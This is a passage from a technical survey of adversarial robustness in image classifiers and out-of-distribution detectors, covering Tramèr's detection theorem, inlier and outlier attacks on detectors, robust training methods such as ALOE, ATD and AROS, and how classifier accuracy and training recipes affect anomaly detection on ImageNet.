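When a paper gave only separate error rates, Tramèr added them up. A 2021 detector from Jayaram Raghuram and colleagues had a 5% error rate on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, wrongly rejected up to 20% of normal pictures and missed up to 19% of attacked ones. These rates total 44%, which implies robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier at half the distance had 10% robust accuracy. Raghuram and colleagues had used adaptive attacks, so the most likely explanation for the gap is that those attacks were too weak. On handwritten digits, they allowed changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. No detector can do well in that setting, because the attacker can replace a 3 with an 8.

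Most of the other papers had tested only fixed attacks. Tramèr reads their figures as estimates of the worst case, a stronger claim than some of their measurements support. A detector may catch 81% of the examples generated by four known attacks without this implying anything about classifiers. The comparison shows that such figures can't be treated as robust accuracy.

Certified defences avoid the problem of weak attacks, because they come with a proof that no attack within the budget succeeds. The best certified classifier Tramèr considered had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4 steps, so the converse theorem predicts a detector with 39% at 8 steps. A certified detector built independently by other researchers reached 37% at that budget. At twice those budgets, the classifier reached 33% and the detector 32%. The match is close, but it rests on only two pairs of numbers. Tramèr also says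 that the theorem means less for certified defences, since anyone with unlimited computing time could certify an ordinary robust classifier by checking every image within the budget.

### How far the theorem reaches

The classifier $g$ is too slow to use in practice. With $\varepsilon/2$ equal to 4 steps, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture has up to nine possibilities, so a complete search would cover about $9^{3072}$ pictures. A fast robust detector could therefore exist without any fast robust classifier. Researchers have proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that learning a robust classifier is computationally hard for certain artificial problems, and the theorem doesn't rule out a practical detector for those problems.

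Tramèr answers that nobody knows how to turn extra computing time into robustness on natural images. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training pictures. Accuracy is lower on new pictures, and the evidence suggests that raising it takes more data. His construction turns a trained detector into a classifier without further data, so a detector that implied a much more robust classifier would somehow have overcome the data shortage. Future work could overturn this judgement about current methods, but whoever announces such a detector bears the burden of proof.

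The proof also needs the triangle inequality, which some realistic attacks don't satisfy. For example, if an attacker may put one small sticker anywhere on a picture, a sticker in the top left corner is allowed, and so is one in the bottom right, but not both together. Two permitted changes in a row can then lead outside the region where the detector is reliable, so the proof doesn't apply to this attack. Detecting stickers might therefore be much easier than classifying pictures correctly in spite of them.

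The theorem assumes that every picture starts out with a correct label, so it doesn't cover out-of-distribution inputs such as house numbers, or attacks that disguise them as normal inputs. It also doesn't cover jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to break its rules), because their writers don't have to stay within a fixed distance of an original input.

### Detectors since 2025

Papers on new detectors still report very high scores. *FeatureLens* (2025) computes 51 statistics of an image, including measures of frequency, edges and texture, and reports high accuracy even on attacks absent from training. *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025) claims "almost perfect accuracy" on several data sets and attacks. If these results held for every attack within the perturbation budget, they would imply almost perfect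 classifiers at half that budget, which nobody has. The results are therefore believable only for the attacks tested, which makes them much less useful.

Adaptive testing has become more common. *USAD* (2026) gives the attacker full access to the classifier and detector, and *GraphRectify* (2026) uses attacks that target both together. *TriScore* (2026), which proposes a post-hoc detector for foreign inputs, shows how much adaptive testing can change a result. The table gives the share of attacked pictures that the classifier got wrong and the detector accepted, with the threshold set to reject 5% of normal pictures.

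| Network | Attack on the classifier only | Strongest attack on both |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 86.5% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 99.3% |

Swin-T appeared safest under the attack that ignored the detector but did worst under the attack that took it into account. The images from the second attack also evaded several standard scores at least 99% of the time, including maximum softmax probability and the energy score, although the attack had not targeted those scores. *TriScore* states that its method is not robust to such an attacker. In a review of older defences, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. It lists adversarial training among the few defences that have held up, but notes its cost and its weakness against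 unfamiliar kinds of attack.

A detector may still be useful where nobody adapts their attacks to it. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) studies classifiers in particle physics, where there is no attacker and perturbed collision events are used to expose weaknesses in an analysis. Its detectors learned to separate clean events from perturbed ones and were tested on perturbed events from other training runs. On Higgs boson data, they cut the attack success rate to between 5% and 8%, lower than adversarial training did. The same approach may stop human attackers who run published attack software and do not know about the detector, but even under that condition, six of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined did much worse than claimed.

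## Attacks on anomaly detectors and training that resists them

The attacks described so far start from a photo of a known class and aim for a wrong label. An attacker can also target the detector that screens a classifier's inputs, and can start from any picture, including a photo of a house number that the detector would normally reject. Tramèr's theorem doesn't cover such pictures, so we know about the robustness of these detectors mainly from experiments.

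### Two ways to fool a detector

*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes two attacks on a system that reads traffic signs. In an outlier attack, someone slightly alters a picture of a mailbox so that the detector accepts it, and the classifier, which knows only traffic signs, may then label it a stop sign. In an inlier attack, someone alters a picture of a real stop sign so that the detector rejects it and the car doesn't respond.

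Let $P$ be the distribution of normal pictures and $Q$ that of foreign ones, and let $g(x)=1$ mean that the detector accepts $x$. If both kinds are equally common, the detector's error under attack is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\mathbf{1}[g(x+\delta)=0]\;+\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\mathbf{1}[g(x+\delta)=1].$$

An attack doesn't change the correct verdict, since a picture of a mailbox still shows a mailbox after each colour value changes by a few steps. The attacker runs PGD on the detector's score, lowering it for normal pictures and raising it for foreign ones. If the detector uses softmax probabilities, the attacker pushes the ten probabilities towards 10% each for a normal picture, such as a cat, and towards a single class for a foreign one, such as a house number.

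Researchers then compute AUROC on the altered pictures. A detector that gives every picture the same score gets 50% with or without an attack. A detector whose score depends on the picture can fall below 50%, because the attacker makes normal pictures score as more anomalous and foreign pictures score as more normal. At 0%, the detector rates every altered foreign picture as more normal than every altered normal one.

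### Why ordinary detection gives little protection

In 2019 Matthias Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf proved that a common type of network becomes extremely confident far from its training data. Each unit in a ReLU network outputs either zero or its input, whichever is larger, so the network divides the space of inputs into regions and is linear within each one. Multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. Eventually $\alpha x$ enters a region that it never leaves, where the logits are

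$$z(\alpha x)=\alpha Vx+a$$

for a fixed matrix $V$ and vector $a$. The gap between two classes $k$ and $l$ is then

$$z_k-z_l=\alpha\big[(Vx)_k-(Vx)_l\big]+a_k-a_l.$$

If class $k$ has the largest entry in $Vx$, its lead over every other class grows without limit and its softmax probability approaches 100%. Whatever the training data, this happens in almost every direction unless two rows of $V$ are identical. A detector that uses maximum softmax probability therefore accepts these inputs, and so does one that uses the energy score if the leading logit keeps growing. A detector that uses a distance score usually rejects them, because the features move away from the class averages.

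Colour values have a minimum and a maximum, so no real picture is infinitely far from the training data. The theorem still shows that nothing in the design of such a network makes its confidence fall as inputs become less like that data.

Small perturbations cause a different problem, which also affects distance scores. A detector can have a nearly perfect AUROC and still be very sensitive to them, because AUROC depends only on the scores of the test pictures, not on how fast the score changes around them. For a small ε, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can move the score by at most about $\varepsilon\|\nabla s(x)\|_1$, where the norm sums the score's sensitivity to every colour value. Suppose the average scores of normal and foreign pictures differ by 1. With 3,072 colour values and a budget of 8/255, the attacker can close that gap if the score's derivatives average only about 0.01 in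 size.

### How far detectors fall

Chen and colleagues attacked detectors on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of one step, altering both normal images and images from six out-of-distribution data sets. AUROC fell from 91.6% to 10.3% for maximum softmax probability and from 88.5% to 32.5% for the Mahalanobis score. Outlier exposure was the best of the three without an attack, at 98.5%, but fell to 25.1%. It held up better when traffic signs were the normal data, with an AUROC of 96.1% at a budget of one step and 66.9% at four.

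Larger networks trained on more data are also vulnerable. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, studied a large vision transformer that distinguishes CIFAR-100 pictures from CIFAR-10 pictures. This is a hard test because the two data sets look alike and differ only in their classes, but the best detectors had exceeded the human benchmark of about 96%. Fort altered only the out-of-distribution pictures, with a budget of one step.

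| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| CLIP | 94.7% | Below 10% |

CLIP measures how well a picture matches a text. To use it as a detector, an engineer lists the names of the normal and foreign classes and scores each picture by its best match among the normal names minus its best match among the foreign ones. This detector needs no training on the normal pictures, but it was the easiest to fool. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to one Gaussian fitted to all the normal data from the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, resisted attacks best. Averaging the relative distances from two networks raised the AUROC under attack to 78.6%.

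The attacker in these tests had an advantage, however, because Fort altered the CIFAR pictures after enlarging them to the transformer's input size of 384 × 384 pixels. This gave the attack 144 times as many values to change as the original 32 × 32 pictures would have. When the attack was restricted to the original pixels, the Mahalanobis detector's score fell only from 98.0% to 93.1%. The same budget of one step per value can therefore allow a much stronger attack at a higher resolution.

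The relative distance also failed against a stronger attack. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) attacked transformer detectors by altering both normal and foreign pictures, with a budget of 8 steps. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and eight foreign sets, the Mahalanobis score fell from 99.5% to 0.0% and the relative version from 95.1% to 2.5%.

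Some defences looked robust because their inventors attacked the wrong part of the system. OSAD, for example, adds denoising layers to an adversarially trained classifier, and its inventors tested its detection by attacking the classifier. Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured an AUROC of 81.3% when they altered normal images with this kind of attack, but only 54.4% when they attacked the detection score directly.

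In 2024, Peter Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 post-hoc detectors against adversarial examples and pointed out that published results are hard to compare because studies don't use common attack settings. The attacks in *TriScore* showed that post-hoc scores are still easy to fool.

### Lowering confidence around foreign pictures

Outlier exposure teaches a classifier to be unconfident on each outlier picture it sees, but an attacker only has to find a confident point nearby. Hein and colleagues proposed ACET, which lowers confidence throughout a small region around each outlier. Write $p_\theta(k\mid x)$ for the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$, and $p_{\text{out}}$ for the distribution of the outliers, which in ACET are mostly noise pictures. The objective is

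$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_0}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{out}}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\,\max_k\,\log p_\theta(k\mid x+\delta)\Big].$$

For the second term of its loss, ACET searches around each outlier for the point where the network is most confident, then trains the network to be less confident there. The first term uses unaltered normal pictures, so ACET does not directly protect against inlier attacks.

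Chen and colleagues' method, ALOE, trains against both:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_0}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{out}}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\,-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\log p_\theta(k\mid x+\delta)\Big].$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second is smallest when the network gives all $K$ classes equal probability, so training pushes the network to do this even at the worst point around each outlier. The outliers came from a large collection of tiny web images, from which Chen and colleagues removed images that also appear in CIFAR. RATIO, which Maximilian Augustin, Alexander Meinke and Hein also published in 2020, uses the same objective with an ℓ2 budget.

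Chen and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10 with a budget of one step. Adversarial training on normal pictures alone gave an attacked AUROC of 66.7%. Adding unaltered outliers raised it to 78.4%, and altering the outliers as well raised it to 91.3%. Classification accuracy was 93.9%, almost the same as the ordinary network's 94.1%. But the attacked FPR95 was 54.0%, so the detector would still accept more than half of the altered foreign pictures.

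### Finding better outliers

ALOE's results depend on which outliers it trains on, and that choice matters more under attack. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) explain why in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, using an example with one feature. Suppose normal inputs have values between 0 and 9, foreign inputs have values between 11 and 20, and an attacker can move any input by 1. Any threshold between 9 and 11 separates the two groups when there is no attacker, but only a threshold of exactly 10 separates them under attack.

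Training outliers close to the normal data help more than distant ones. If the outliers start at 11, training against the attacker forces the threshold to 10. If they start at 15, any threshold between 10 and 14 separates the attacked training data perfectly, and the engineer cannot tell which is best. With a threshold of 14, an attacker can get every foreign input between 11 and 15 accepted, which is 44% of all foreign inputs if they are evenly spread.

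ATOM, published by Jiefeng Chen and colleagues in 2021, searches a large pool for the outliers most informative for the current network and trains on altered versions of them. RODEO, from 2024, instead creates outliers, using CLIP and an image generator to produce pictures that belong to no normal class but share the style of the normal data.

ATD, the method of Azizmalayeri and colleagues, generates features instead of pictures, because features have fewer dimensions and are easier to imitate. It starts from a classifier that has already had adversarial training and removes the last layer, which leaves a feature extractor $h$. A generator $G$ then turns random numbers $u$ into fake features, while a discriminator $D$ learns to output a high value for normal inputs and a low one for everything else:

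$$\begin{aligned}\min_G\max_D\;&\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0}\Big[\log\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}D(h(x+\delta))\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{out}}}\Big[\log\big(1-\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}D(h(x+\delta))\big)\Big]\\&+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_u\Big[\log\big(1-D(G(u))\big)\Big].\end{aligned}$$

The first two terms train the discriminator on altered normal pictures and altered real outliers (here, photographs of food). The third uses unaltered fake features, because the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator.

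### Certified bounds

All of these methods use PGD to look for the worst perturbation, so a stronger attack may find one that training missed. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein avoided this in 2020 with GOOD, which trains on a proven upper limit for the network's confidence. The method, called interval bound propagation, works as follows:

1. Start with the range that each colour value can take within the attacker's budget.
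2. Calculate from these ranges the lowest and highest value that each unit in the first layer could take, then repeat for every later layer.
3. At the end, calculate an upper limit $u_{kl}$ on the difference $z_k-z_l$ between every pair of logits.

The softmax formula then limits the confidence for any perturbation in the budget:

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\max_k\,p_\theta(k\mid x+\delta)\;\le\;\max_k\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\ne k}e^{-u_{kl}}}.$$

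If every $u_{kl}$ is 0.5 in a ten-class network, no attack within the budget can raise the confidence above about 15.5%. GOOD trains the network to make this limit small on outliers. Comparing the limits for test outliers with the scores of unaltered normal images gives a lower bound on the AUROC under any outlier attack within the budget. GOOD gives no guarantee against inlier attacks.

The ranges get wider at each layer, so the limit on confidence can be far above what any attack could reach. Training a network to keep the limit low also reduces accuracy. In 2022 Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein made this loss smaller by combining an ordinary classifier with a separate certified detector. They also broke two earlier defences with better-designed attacks, which is a good reason to prefer defences that come with a proof.

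### Returning features to an equilibrium

AROS, the method of Mirzaei and Mathis, borrows from control theory, where a stable system is designed to return to equilibrium after a small push. AROS treats an image's features as the system's starting position and an attack as the push.

1. Train a classifier adversarially on normal pictures and keep its features.
2. Fit a Gaussian to the features of each class and sample from its unlikely regions to get fake foreign features.
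3. Let each feature vector $z$ move for a fixed time according to $dz/dt=f(z)$, where $f$ is a small trained network.
4. Classify the final position as normal or foreign.

A point $z^*$ is an equilibrium if $f(z^*)=0$. Nearby positions return to it if every eigenvalue of the matrix of derivatives $J$ at that point has a negative real part. This is guaranteed if each diagonal entry of $J$ is negative and larger in size than the other entries in its row combined. AROS therefore adds penalties to the ordinary classification loss:

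$$\gamma_1\|f(z)\|_2+\gamma_2\exp\Big(\sum_iJ_{ii}\Big)+\gamma_3\exp\Big(\sum_i\big(-|J_{ii}|+\sum_{j\ne i}|J_{ij}|\big)\Big).$$

The first penalty places the features near an equilibrium, the second makes the diagonal entries negative, and the third makes them dominate their rows. (Mirzaei and Mathis print the second with a minus sign before the sum, which would reward positive entries. Their description of the penalty requires the sign used here.)

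The mathematics doesn't guarantee that the detector will resist attacks. The penalties encourage stability at the training points but don't ensure it elsewhere, and the theorem covers only states near an equilibrium. The theorem also doesn't limit how far an attack on the image can move the features that the system starts from.

### Results under stronger attacks

The table gives clean and attacked AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. The attacks altered both normal and foreign pictures. The classifier accuracies are for the networks that Chen and colleagues trained with a budget of one step. The score is maximum softmax probability in the first two rows and for the ordinary adversarial training in the third.

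| Training | Classifier accuracy | Budget 1, six foreign sets (Chen and colleagues) | Budget 8, eight foreign sets (Azizmalayeri and colleagues) | Budget 8, CIFAR-100 as foreign (Mirzaei and Mathis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 91.6% / 10.3% | 97.5% / 0.2% | 87.9% / 0.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.6% | 98.5% / 25.1% | – | – |
| Adversarial, normal pictures only | 93.0% | 87.2% / 66.7% | 73.5% / 17.4% | 79.3% / 16.0% |
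| ALOE | 93.9% | 98.3% / 91.3% (own method) | 84.3% / 28.7% | 78.8% / 16.1% |
| ATOM | – | – | 98.3% / 6.7% | 94.2% / 1.6% |
| ATD | – | – | 94.3% / 69.3% (own method) | 82.0% / 37.1% |
| RODEO | – | – | – | 75.6% / 37.8% |
| AROS | – | – | – | 88.2% / 80.1% (own method) |

Chen and colleagues used 10 iterations of PGD. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used 10 for most methods but 100 for ATD and ATOM, and Mirzaei and Mathis used 1,000 with ten random starts. None of the three papers includes ACET, RATIO or GOOD in its main comparison.

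ALOE's good result doesn't extend to the standard budget. Even after Azizmalayeri and colleagues retrained it for a budget of 8 steps, it fell well below 50%. ATOM detects anomalies extremely well when no pictures are altered, but it has almost no resistance when the attacker can alter normal pictures as well as foreign ones. When the attacker altered only foreign pictures, which is the attack ATOM was built for, its AUROC was 44.7%.

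Tests by Mirzaei and Mathis partly confirmed ATD's robustness. Its AUROC under attack was 59.8% on Places, a collection of scenes, but only 39.0% on house numbers and 37.1% on CIFAR-100. Its original average of 69.3% included easy out-of-distribution datasets such as handwritten digits. RODEO's results varied more, from 37.8% on CIFAR-100 to 85.1% on LSUN, another collection of scenes, where it beat AROS by almost three points.

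These retests come from people with rival methods, and Mirzaei was also RODEO's first author. Some of the figures must also be wrong. For both ALOE and ATD, Mirzaei and Mathis report the same LSUN result and the same iSUN result whether the normal data are CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Networks trained on different data are very unlikely to match to the decimal on all four results.

AROS has by far the highest attacked score in the table, but that figure comes only from its inventors, who tested it widely. AutoAttack lowered its AUROC to 78.9%, and doubling the PGD budget to 16 steps lowered it to 70.3%. At that budget, attacks designed on other networks did less damage than PGD, which suggests PGD was getting some useful information from the gradients.

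When Mirzaei and Mathis replaced the adversarially trained features with ordinary ones, AROS still had an attacked AUROC of 56.7%, which gives reason to doubt their results. An attacker can usually change ordinary features a lot, and if a foreign picture ends up with the same features as a normal one, no later layer can tell them apart. A system that brings nearby positions to the same end point may also leave very small gradients, so PGD could fail even though adversarial examples exist. Their most severe test, Adaptive AutoAttack, adjusts its own settings but isn't designed specifically to attack AROS. A better test would ignore the stabilising layer and alter foreign pictures until their features match those of normal ones. Until someone outside the project has tried this, 80.1% is best treated as an upper estimate.

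An attacked score near 50% can also be misleading. AdvRAD uses an image generator to clean pictures before scoring them, and Mirzaei and Mathis measured its AUROC at 49.0% under attack. This is higher than ATD's 37.1%, but AdvRAD's score fell only a little because it was 61.0% without an attack, already close to the 50% of random guessing.

Training a detector to resist attacks doesn't necessarily help it when images have ordinary corruptions. Mirzaei and Mathis applied 15 common corruptions to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The average AUROC was 71.5% for ALOE and 73.7% for ATD, about the same as for VOS (72.5%), which uses no adversarial training. AROS reached 81.8%.

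### Does a robust classifier make a robust detector?

A robust classifier provides useful features, but in most tests the detector also needed its own training. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its prediction the same when an in-distribution image is changed slightly. It uses no out-of-distribution images, so it does not train the network to be less confident on them. Augustin and colleagues showed in the RATIO paper that adversarially trained classifiers can be overconfident on out-of-distribution inputs.

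Chen and colleagues provide the clearest comparison, because two of their networks were almost equally robust as classifiers. Under an attack on the classifier with a budget of one step, the network adversarially trained only on in-distribution images had 84.8% accuracy, and the network trained with ALOE had 84.0%. Under an attack on the detector, their AUROCs were 66.7% and 91.3%, respectively. The difference must come from ALOE's training on out-of-distribution images.

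Changing the score doesn't close the gap at a budget of 8 steps. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tried four scores on adversarially trained classifiers, including some trained with HAT, a variant of adversarial training that loses less clean accuracy. The best combination of classifier and score had an AUROC of 41.5% under attack, below the 50% that results from giving every picture the same score.

Training a detector on ordinary features works even less well. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues built ATD on a classifier without adversarial training, its AUROC under attack was 2.9%. With robust features but ordinary training for the discriminator, it was 51.1%, about the level of guessing. With adversarial training for both, it was 69.3%. The robust features contributed most of the gain.

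The main contrary evidence comes from SODEF, a classifier with stability penalties like those in AROS. Mirzaei and Mathis used it as a detector without training it on foreign images. With CIFAR-100 as the foreign data, its AUROC under attack was between 57.7% and 65.3%, depending on the detection score used, while an adversarially trained classifier reached at most 27.8%. If this result holds under attacks designed for the stabilising layer, some robust classifiers would make moderately robust detectors without further training.

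## Whether better classifiers make better anomaly detectors

Most anomaly detectors never face an attacker, and many take their scores from an ordinary classifier. Training a more accurate classifier might therefore improve the detector without further work, but it might also make the detector worse. A network that has fitted its ten classes very closely might assign every picture to one of them with high confidence, even a picture of a house number, which belongs to none of them.

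### The evidence that accuracy helps

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained networks on some classes of a data set and tested whether a detector could flag pictures from the rest. With CIFAR-10, for example, they trained on six classes and treated the other four as unknown. Across several data sets and three training methods, accuracy on the known classes correlated at 0.95 with the detector's AUROC. Part of this correlation probably comes from differences between the data sets, since handwritten digits are easier than photographs both to classify and to separate from new classes.

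Their ImageNet test avoids that problem, because all the networks recognised the same 1,000 classes. The foreign classes came from a larger version of ImageNet. Across different network designs, the correlation was 0.88 when the foreign classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they didn't. Within one family, the ResNets, it was at least 0.99 in both cases.

Vaze and colleagues also tested whether improving a classifier improves detection. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the standard small network had a published AUROC of 57.7% with maximum softmax probability as the score. Longer training, stronger random alterations of the training images and softened labels raised it to 82.7%, above the 79.3% that the best specialised method had reached. When they gave another leading method the same improvements, its average over six benchmarks was within 0.03 points of the average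 for a detector that uses the largest logit as its score. Much of the reported progress in detection may therefore have come from better classifiers.

They explain the link through calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

$$P(\hat y=y\mid\text{confidence}=p)=p\quad\text{for every }p.$$

With unlimited data, a network that minimises the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is perfectly calibrated. Networks with lower test error should be closer to that ideal, so their low confidence should be a more reliable warning. But calibration concerns only pictures of known classes, so a perfectly calibrated classifier could still give every picture of a house number 98% confidence. This argument therefore holds only if whatever makes a network unsure about a hard cat photo also makes it unsure about a new class.

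Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, examined 525 published ImageNet classifiers. They took classes from the larger collection ImageNet-21k and removed any that overlapped with the classifiers' 1,000 known classes. For each network, they sorted the remaining classes by the average confidence it gave them and built eleven tests, from the easiest classes to the hardest. On the hardest test, detection was close to guessing. Every network labelled most photos of the viceroy butterfly, one of the hardest classes, as the similar-looking monarch.

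Galil and colleagues found that accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.65 with AUROC, higher than that of any other property they examined. Among the most accurate fifth of the networks, the correlation fell to between 0.34 and 0.43. AUROC in that group correlated more strongly, at 0.54 to 0.77, with how well a network's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Above the baseline

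Those comparisons mixed networks of different designs and sizes, some with extra training data, so accuracy wasn't the only thing that varied. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) kept the design and data fixed. They took 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in different ways, none tuned for detection, and tested each with 21 post-hoc detectors on eight foreign data sets. These ranged from photographs of similar classes to handwritten digits and artificial images that imitate sensor failures.

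Among networks up to the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 (76.19%), AUROC tended to rise with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level, the correlation was −0.08, and across all the networks it was only 0.04.

The correlation of −0.08 seems to pool the separate results of every detector, so differences between detectors hide much of the effect of the networks. Krumpl and colleagues also give each network's average AUROC over all detectors and foreign sets. Among the 26 networks more accurate than the original, this average has a rank correlation of about −0.5 with accuracy. The most accurate network (80.9%) has the lowest average AUROC of the 26 (74.3%).

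Higher accuracy doesn't seem to cause the harm. AugMix and MixUp both alter the training images, and both gave an accuracy of 77.6%, but the average AUROC was 89.7% with AugMix and 84.1% with MixUp. The difference must come from other effects of the training on the network.

### Softer labels and compressed features

MixUp blends two training pictures and their labels in the same proportions, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% truck gets a label of 70% cat and 30% truck. CutMix pastes a patch of one picture into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. The second training recipe of the software library TorchVision uses both, along with label smoothing, which takes a small share of each label from the correct class and spreads it over all the classes.

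Label smoothing shows most simply how such methods can narrow the range of the logits. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the correct class's logit pulls further ahead of the others. Now spread a share $\alpha$ of the label evenly over $K$ classes. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the softened label, which happens when the correct logit leads every other by

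$$\log\frac{1-\alpha+\alpha/K}{\alpha/K}.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the loss is lowest at a lead of 9.1 and rises for any larger lead. This weakens the signal for a detector that recognises normal pictures by their unusually large logits.

Krumpl and colleagues measured this compression in four of their networks, trained with the original method, MixUp, CutMix and the TorchVision recipe. In that order, the features in the last layer varied progressively less and became smaller overall. With the TorchVision recipe, the share of features close to zero was more than a hundred times the original network's. The largest logits also fell into a narrower range and overlapped more between normal and foreign pictures.

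The table gives FPR95, the share of foreign pictures accepted, with nature photographs from iNaturalist as the foreign pictures. The detector ReAct caps unusually large feature values before it computes a score, because foreign pictures produce an irregular pattern of such values in an ordinary network.

| Training | Accuracy | FPR95, largest logit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
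| MixUp | 77.6% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision recipe | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

Replacing the original network with the most accurate one would raise accuracy by almost five points, but ReAct would then accept nearly nine in ten out-of-distribution images instead of one in six.

The same network is also evidence against the calibration argument. It is more accurate than the original, but its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is 41.3%, compared with 3.6% for the original. This is consistent with the theory, because minimising cross-entropy gives true probabilities only when the labels are the true ones, and this recipe trains on softened labels. Across all 56 networks, the correlation between calibration error and AUROC was only −0.17, and nearly all of it came from the adversarially trained networks.

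Vaze and colleagues also used label smoothing and strong augmentation, yet their detector improved. Their small network started out much weaker than ResNet-50 with its original training, so it had more to gain from learning the classes better, and that gain may have outweighed any compression.

### Matching the detector to the network

Krumpl and colleagues then divided the variation in AUROC among its possible sources. The type of foreign data accounted for 34%, the training method alone for 10%, the choice of detector alone for 7%, and the pairing of method and detector for another 21%. When they left out the foreign classes most similar to ImageNet's, on which every detector struggles, the share due to pairing rose to about a third. The ranking of detectors on one network may therefore not hold on another.

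Galil and colleagues had seen signs of this in 2023. Using the largest logit instead of the largest softmax probability made detection worse for most of their networks, but improved it by 10.6% for the best one, a large vision transformer.

One way in which detectors differ is how they treat normal pictures that the classifier gets wrong. Krumpl and colleagues compared three:

| Detector | Right answers vs wrong answers | Foreign vs correctly classified normal pictures | Foreign vs misclassified normal pictures |
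|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| KNN | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

All the figures are AUROCs, averaged over the networks and foreign sets. KNN measures how far a picture's features are from those of the nearest training pictures. GRAM records which features tend to occur together at many layers of the network and checks whether a new picture shows the usual combinations.

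Maximum softmax probability partly detects classification mistakes. It gives a low score to a picture of a cat misclassified as a dog, even though the picture is a normal input. GRAM doesn't distinguish correct classifications from mistakes at all, but it labels misclassified normal pictures as normal just as often as correctly classified ones.

This gives a simple reason for accuracy to help some detectors and not others. If the classifier gets a share $a$ of normal pictures right, then

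$$\text{AUROC}=a\cdot\text{AUROC}_{\text{right}}+(1-a)\cdot\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}.$$

With the figures for maximum softmax probability, raising accuracy from 76% to 81% lifts AUROC from 85.2% to 86.3% if nothing else changes. With GRAM's figures, the same increase in accuracy makes no difference. The gain of about one point is small compared with what the strongest training recipes lose by compressing the features. Accuracy also can't explain the whole rise and fall, because Krumpl and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted only correctly classified pictures.

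SCALE, another method that adjusts features before scoring them, had the best average rank of the 21 detectors, but its results varied a lot with the training method. GRAM, from 2020, ranked slightly lower but was more consistent. Krumpl and colleagues reasonably recommend the leading methods for networks with ordinary training, and detectors such as KNN and GRAM for networks trained with strong regularisation. Testing several detectors on the network that will be used is safer still, because performance depends so much on the combination of detector and training method.

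### Adversarial training without an attacker

Most of the networks below 76.19% accuracy had undergone adversarial training, so the rise in detection up to that level largely reflects how much adversarial training worsens detection. These networks have the same design and differ mainly in the perturbation budget used in training, and one trained with a budget of zero serves as a control.

| Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Average AUROC, no attack |
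|---|---|---|
| Control, budget zero | 75.9% | 88.9% |
| ℓ2, budget 0.5 | 73.2% | 87.5% |
| ℓ2, budget 1 | 70.5% | 86.0% |
| ℓ2, budget 3 | 62.9% | 79.9% |
| ℓ2, budget 5 | 56.2% | 74.5% |
| ℓ∞, 1 step | 72.1% | 85.9% |
| ℓ∞, 4 steps | 63.9% | 80.3% |
| ℓ∞, 8 steps | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Adversarial training with a small budget hardly affects detection, but a large budget makes it much worse. This may reconcile the results with those of Galil and colleagues, who compared matched pairs of networks and called adversarial training irrelevant to detection. That would be roughly true of networks trained with small budgets.

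Adversarial training probably also harms anomaly detection in ways other than lowering accuracy, though the evidence here is a single comparison. Another of the 56 networks was trained on pictures repainted in random artistic styles, which removed most of their natural texture. Its accuracy was 60.2%, lower than that of the ℓ2 network with a budget of 3, but its average AUROC was 84.7%, almost five points higher.

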